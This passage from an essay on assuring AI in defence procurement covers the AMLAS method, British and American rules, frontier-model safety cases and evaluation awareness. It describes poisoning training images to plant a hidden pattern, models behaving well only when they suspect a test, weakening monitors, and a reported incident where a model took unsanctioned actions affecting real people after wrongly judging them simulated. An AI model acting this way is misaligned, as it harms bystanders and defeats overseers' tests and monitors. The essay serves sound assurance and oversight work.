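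Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, add that performance can change after delivery as missions and surroundings change, even if the model stays the same. An enemy can speed this up by repainting its ships. An attacker who can alter the training pictures may also be able to teach the model to ignore any ship displaying a certain pattern. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because none of the test pictures would contain the pattern.

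Some of the assurance case still applies unchanged. The model's weights are a file, so the supplier can sign it, record its hash and send it through the gateway like any other software. Running the classifier in an isolated partition can stop it from disturbing the flight controls, even if it misidentifies ships.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

In 2021, Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published a method for the remaining part, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages has a list of evidence to produce and a GSN pattern to fill in. The details about the drone below are invented.

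1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet. Suppose the drone may report no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian ships as warships, and an operator who checks each picture is expected to catch nine errors in ten. The model can then be wrong about 1 in 100. The claim is that this share is sufficient, given the rest of the system. The evidence is the hazard analysis and descriptions of the system and its surroundings.
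2. **Requirements.** They turn that share into requirements that make sense for a model. One covers performance: no more than 1 in 100 civilian ships labelled as warships at up to five kilometres. Another covers robustness: the same limit in rain, spray and low sun. The claim is that these requirements capture the original safety requirement, and the evidence is a review by people who know the sea and the sensors.
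3. **Data.** The claim is that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. Engineers keep separate sets for training, for their own testing and for later verification. The evidence includes the requirements for the data, a log of how people collected and labelled the pictures, and a justification for any gaps.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the model and claim that it meets the requirements on their own test set. They support this with the test results and a log of their decisions, such as why they chose one type of model over another.
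5. **Verification.** Somebody independent tests the finished model on pictures that the developers have never used. The claim is that it still meets the requirements. A log should show that the verification pictures stayed out of the developers' hands.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on the drone and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. The claim is that the drone still meets its safety requirements with the model in place. The evidence also covers how the drone notices unfamiliar conditions and copes with wrong answers.

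After a failure at any stage, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the model confuses hospital ships with warships in fog, they may need more pictures of hospital ships.

AMLAS makes it much harder to rely on a single accuracy figure, because a reviewer can ask where each picture came from and why the requirement is 1 in 100. The main doubt remains in the third stage, because data can be complete only with respect to somebody's list of conditions, and no evidence shows that the list includes everything the drone will meet. The first stage also needs close scrutiny. An operator who has watched the model be right 500 times may stop checking carefully, and if they catch only half the errors, the rate of uncaught errors will be five times the target.

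The method mainly suits models that developers train on labelled examples before delivery. It covers safety but not deliberate attack, so a military programme also has to consider how an enemy could mislead the model, for example by repainting ships or tampering with the images.

### British and American defence rules

The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and published the first part in November 2024. It applies the ministry's five AI principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. The main parts of the ministry must each appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks as well as technical ones, and refer the most serious to senior officials or ministers. A British programme still needs its ordinary safety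 case, and an AMLAS argument could form the part of it that covers the machine-learning model.

The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, from July 2025, explains how to apply the Risk Management Framework to AI systems. Section 3.6 has since given the guide more force. For its proprietary software, the Department of War now allows only AI tools that "were developed with" the guide's requirements and have formal authorisation. Read literally, this would exclude a commercial model whose developer had never heard of the guide, so officials will presumably accept equivalent measures.

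Congress wanted something more binding, so section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Department to create a security framework for the AI it buys and write it into contracts. The framework must cover risks such as poisoned training data, tampering and theft. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026. The framework's status is unclear, and section 3.6, which took effect in September, refers to the 2025 guide but not to the framework. A programme should ask its contracting officer which requirements apply before it invites bids.

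Lugo and Davis examined whether the rules for the software acquisition pathway tell a programme office what to do about AI. They traced two invented programmes through the planning documents. One used AI to combine sensor data and recommend targets, and the other was a conventional flight planner. The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, they found:

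| Concern | Guidance | What the programme must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Sources and label quality of the training data, and what the supplier must hand over for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | How to apply separate guidance on testing AI, which a team may not know about |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
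| Upkeep | Partial | How far performance may fall before retraining or a new authorisation |
| Human oversight | Partial | Which review confirms that operators can override the system |

These ratings are one person's judgement, because only one of the two researchers had direct experience of defence acquisition and he did all the coding. The study also covers only planning, not what happens afterwards. The gaps are still plausible because they are specific. For example, if the classifier gets worse after a year and the contract did not cover the training images, the government may be unable to retrain it.

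The study's list of documents dates from November 2025, so it does not include the 2026 instruction, which fills some of the gaps. The instruction requires each AI-enabled capability to meet measurable performance benchmarks before deployment, and the programme to monitor them in operation. But section 3.6 does not specify what should happen when performance drops. It is also unclear whether data "used to generate or test software" include the images used to train the classifier. Either way, the drone's contract should require a record of those images and set a threshold for retraining.

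### Safety cases for general-purpose models

AMLAS suits a model with one task, such as a ship classifier, but not frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which can write code, plan a mission or help somebody break into a network. Aviation has a standard that sets how much assurance aircraft software needs. No engineering standard does this for frontier models, so developers and governments have borrowed the safety case.

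Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. The template is an "inability" argument, meant to show that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. Its top-level claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

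Developers can test the first subclaim by giving the model hacking tasks. They can't test the second that way, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues' expanded version relies on a quick response instead:

- Claim: the developer takes the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack.
  - Claim: monitoring detects every such attack within one day.
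  - Claim: the developer updates the safety case within five days.
  - Claim: the developer takes the model offline within one more day.
  - Side-claim: these steps follow one another without delay.

The claim in another branch is that seven days is quick enough, because no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after it was detected. This is weak evidence because past attackers did not have the model.

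Barrett and colleagues invented these details for illustration and do not claim that the argument is strong. They attach two defeaters to it: new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, and managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure.

A worked example assigns invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 to the seven elements of this fragment to show how confidence combines. Multiplying them gives about 0.17. Adding the doubts (one minus each probability) gives 1.5, which leaves no guaranteed confidence.

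Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to get the probabilities. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts make estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and told each copy to play an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. The panel then estimated a 67 per cent chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down and a 19 per cent chance that models scheme to get round fine-tuning (extra training).

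These estimates changed by only a few points when the exercise was repeated. But 50 copies of one model are less independent than 50 experts because they learned from the same data, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Nobody can yet check the estimates about defeaters against actual events. Barrett and colleagues would keep human experts in the process for now.

They acknowledge other limits. The arithmetic treats the claims as independent, although the monitoring and the shutdown may depend on the same budget and staff. Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the risk from any remaining doubt, but it is hard to see how anyone could do that for an unknown type of attack. They conclude that the main benefit comes from building and challenging the case.

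It has since become hard to argue that the strongest models are incapable of causing serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models the company had released. The case for releasing them depends on safeguards that block dangerous requests and on limiting who can use the less restricted version.

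Part of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, and then lists limitations. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another, a side-claim about completeness, is that the threat modelling is sufficient. After incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

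### When a model recognises the test

One limitation in that report is that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. This defeater matters to any buyer of a general-purpose model. Suppose the drone's ground station uses such a model to plan search routes, and the supplier reports 1,000 test missions in which the model never exceeded its authority. A reviewer could object that the model may behave well only when it detects a test. This is an undercutting defeater because the claim about real missions could be false even if every test report is accurate.

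The reviewer would then want to know how often a model's awareness of a test changes what it does. Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 reports that readings from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post on these figures, the document gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

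Suppose, as a worst case, that the route planner misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, so that only missions without that suspicion are informative. A thousand informative missions without misbehaviour would support an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the rate of misbehaviour. If the planner suspects a test on 43 per cent of the supplier's missions, only 570 of the thousand are informative, and the limit rises to about 0.5 per cent. If it suspects a test on 90 per cent, only 100 are informative, and the limit is about 3 per cent. Even that limit would be too low if the 100 missions were unusual, for example because they were too uneventful to offer any opportunity for misbehaviour.

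The real effect may be much smaller. Test results lose no value as evidence if the model behaves the same way whether or not it classifies a situation as a likely test, or if it classifies real missions as likely tests just as often. Nobody knows whether either condition holds, so the reviewer can't assume that one does.

A model's awareness of being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

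Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A supplier therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought it was a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence.

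The supplier could start by checking whether the route planner behaves differently when it recognises a test. It could run the same missions in two forms, one copied closely from real mission records and the other obviously artificial, and compare the results. If they differ, the artificial tests are poor evidence. Matching results would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because the model may recognise both forms as tests.

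Monitoring during real missions avoids part of the problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common approach in which another model reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and stops the agent before it does harm. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Invalid reasoning like that in the July incident makes monitoring even harder.

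The most dependable answer is to restrict what the model can do. The route planner could propose routes to a small conventional program that rejects any route outside the approved area. The planner would have no access to the gateway or the manufacturer's signing key. Engineers can specify that program fully, test it and perhaps prove it correct, and their evidence would not depend on whether the model had recognised a test. The planner could still choose a bad route inside the approved area, so the authorising official would still need the behavioural tests, with the doubt about them written beside the results.
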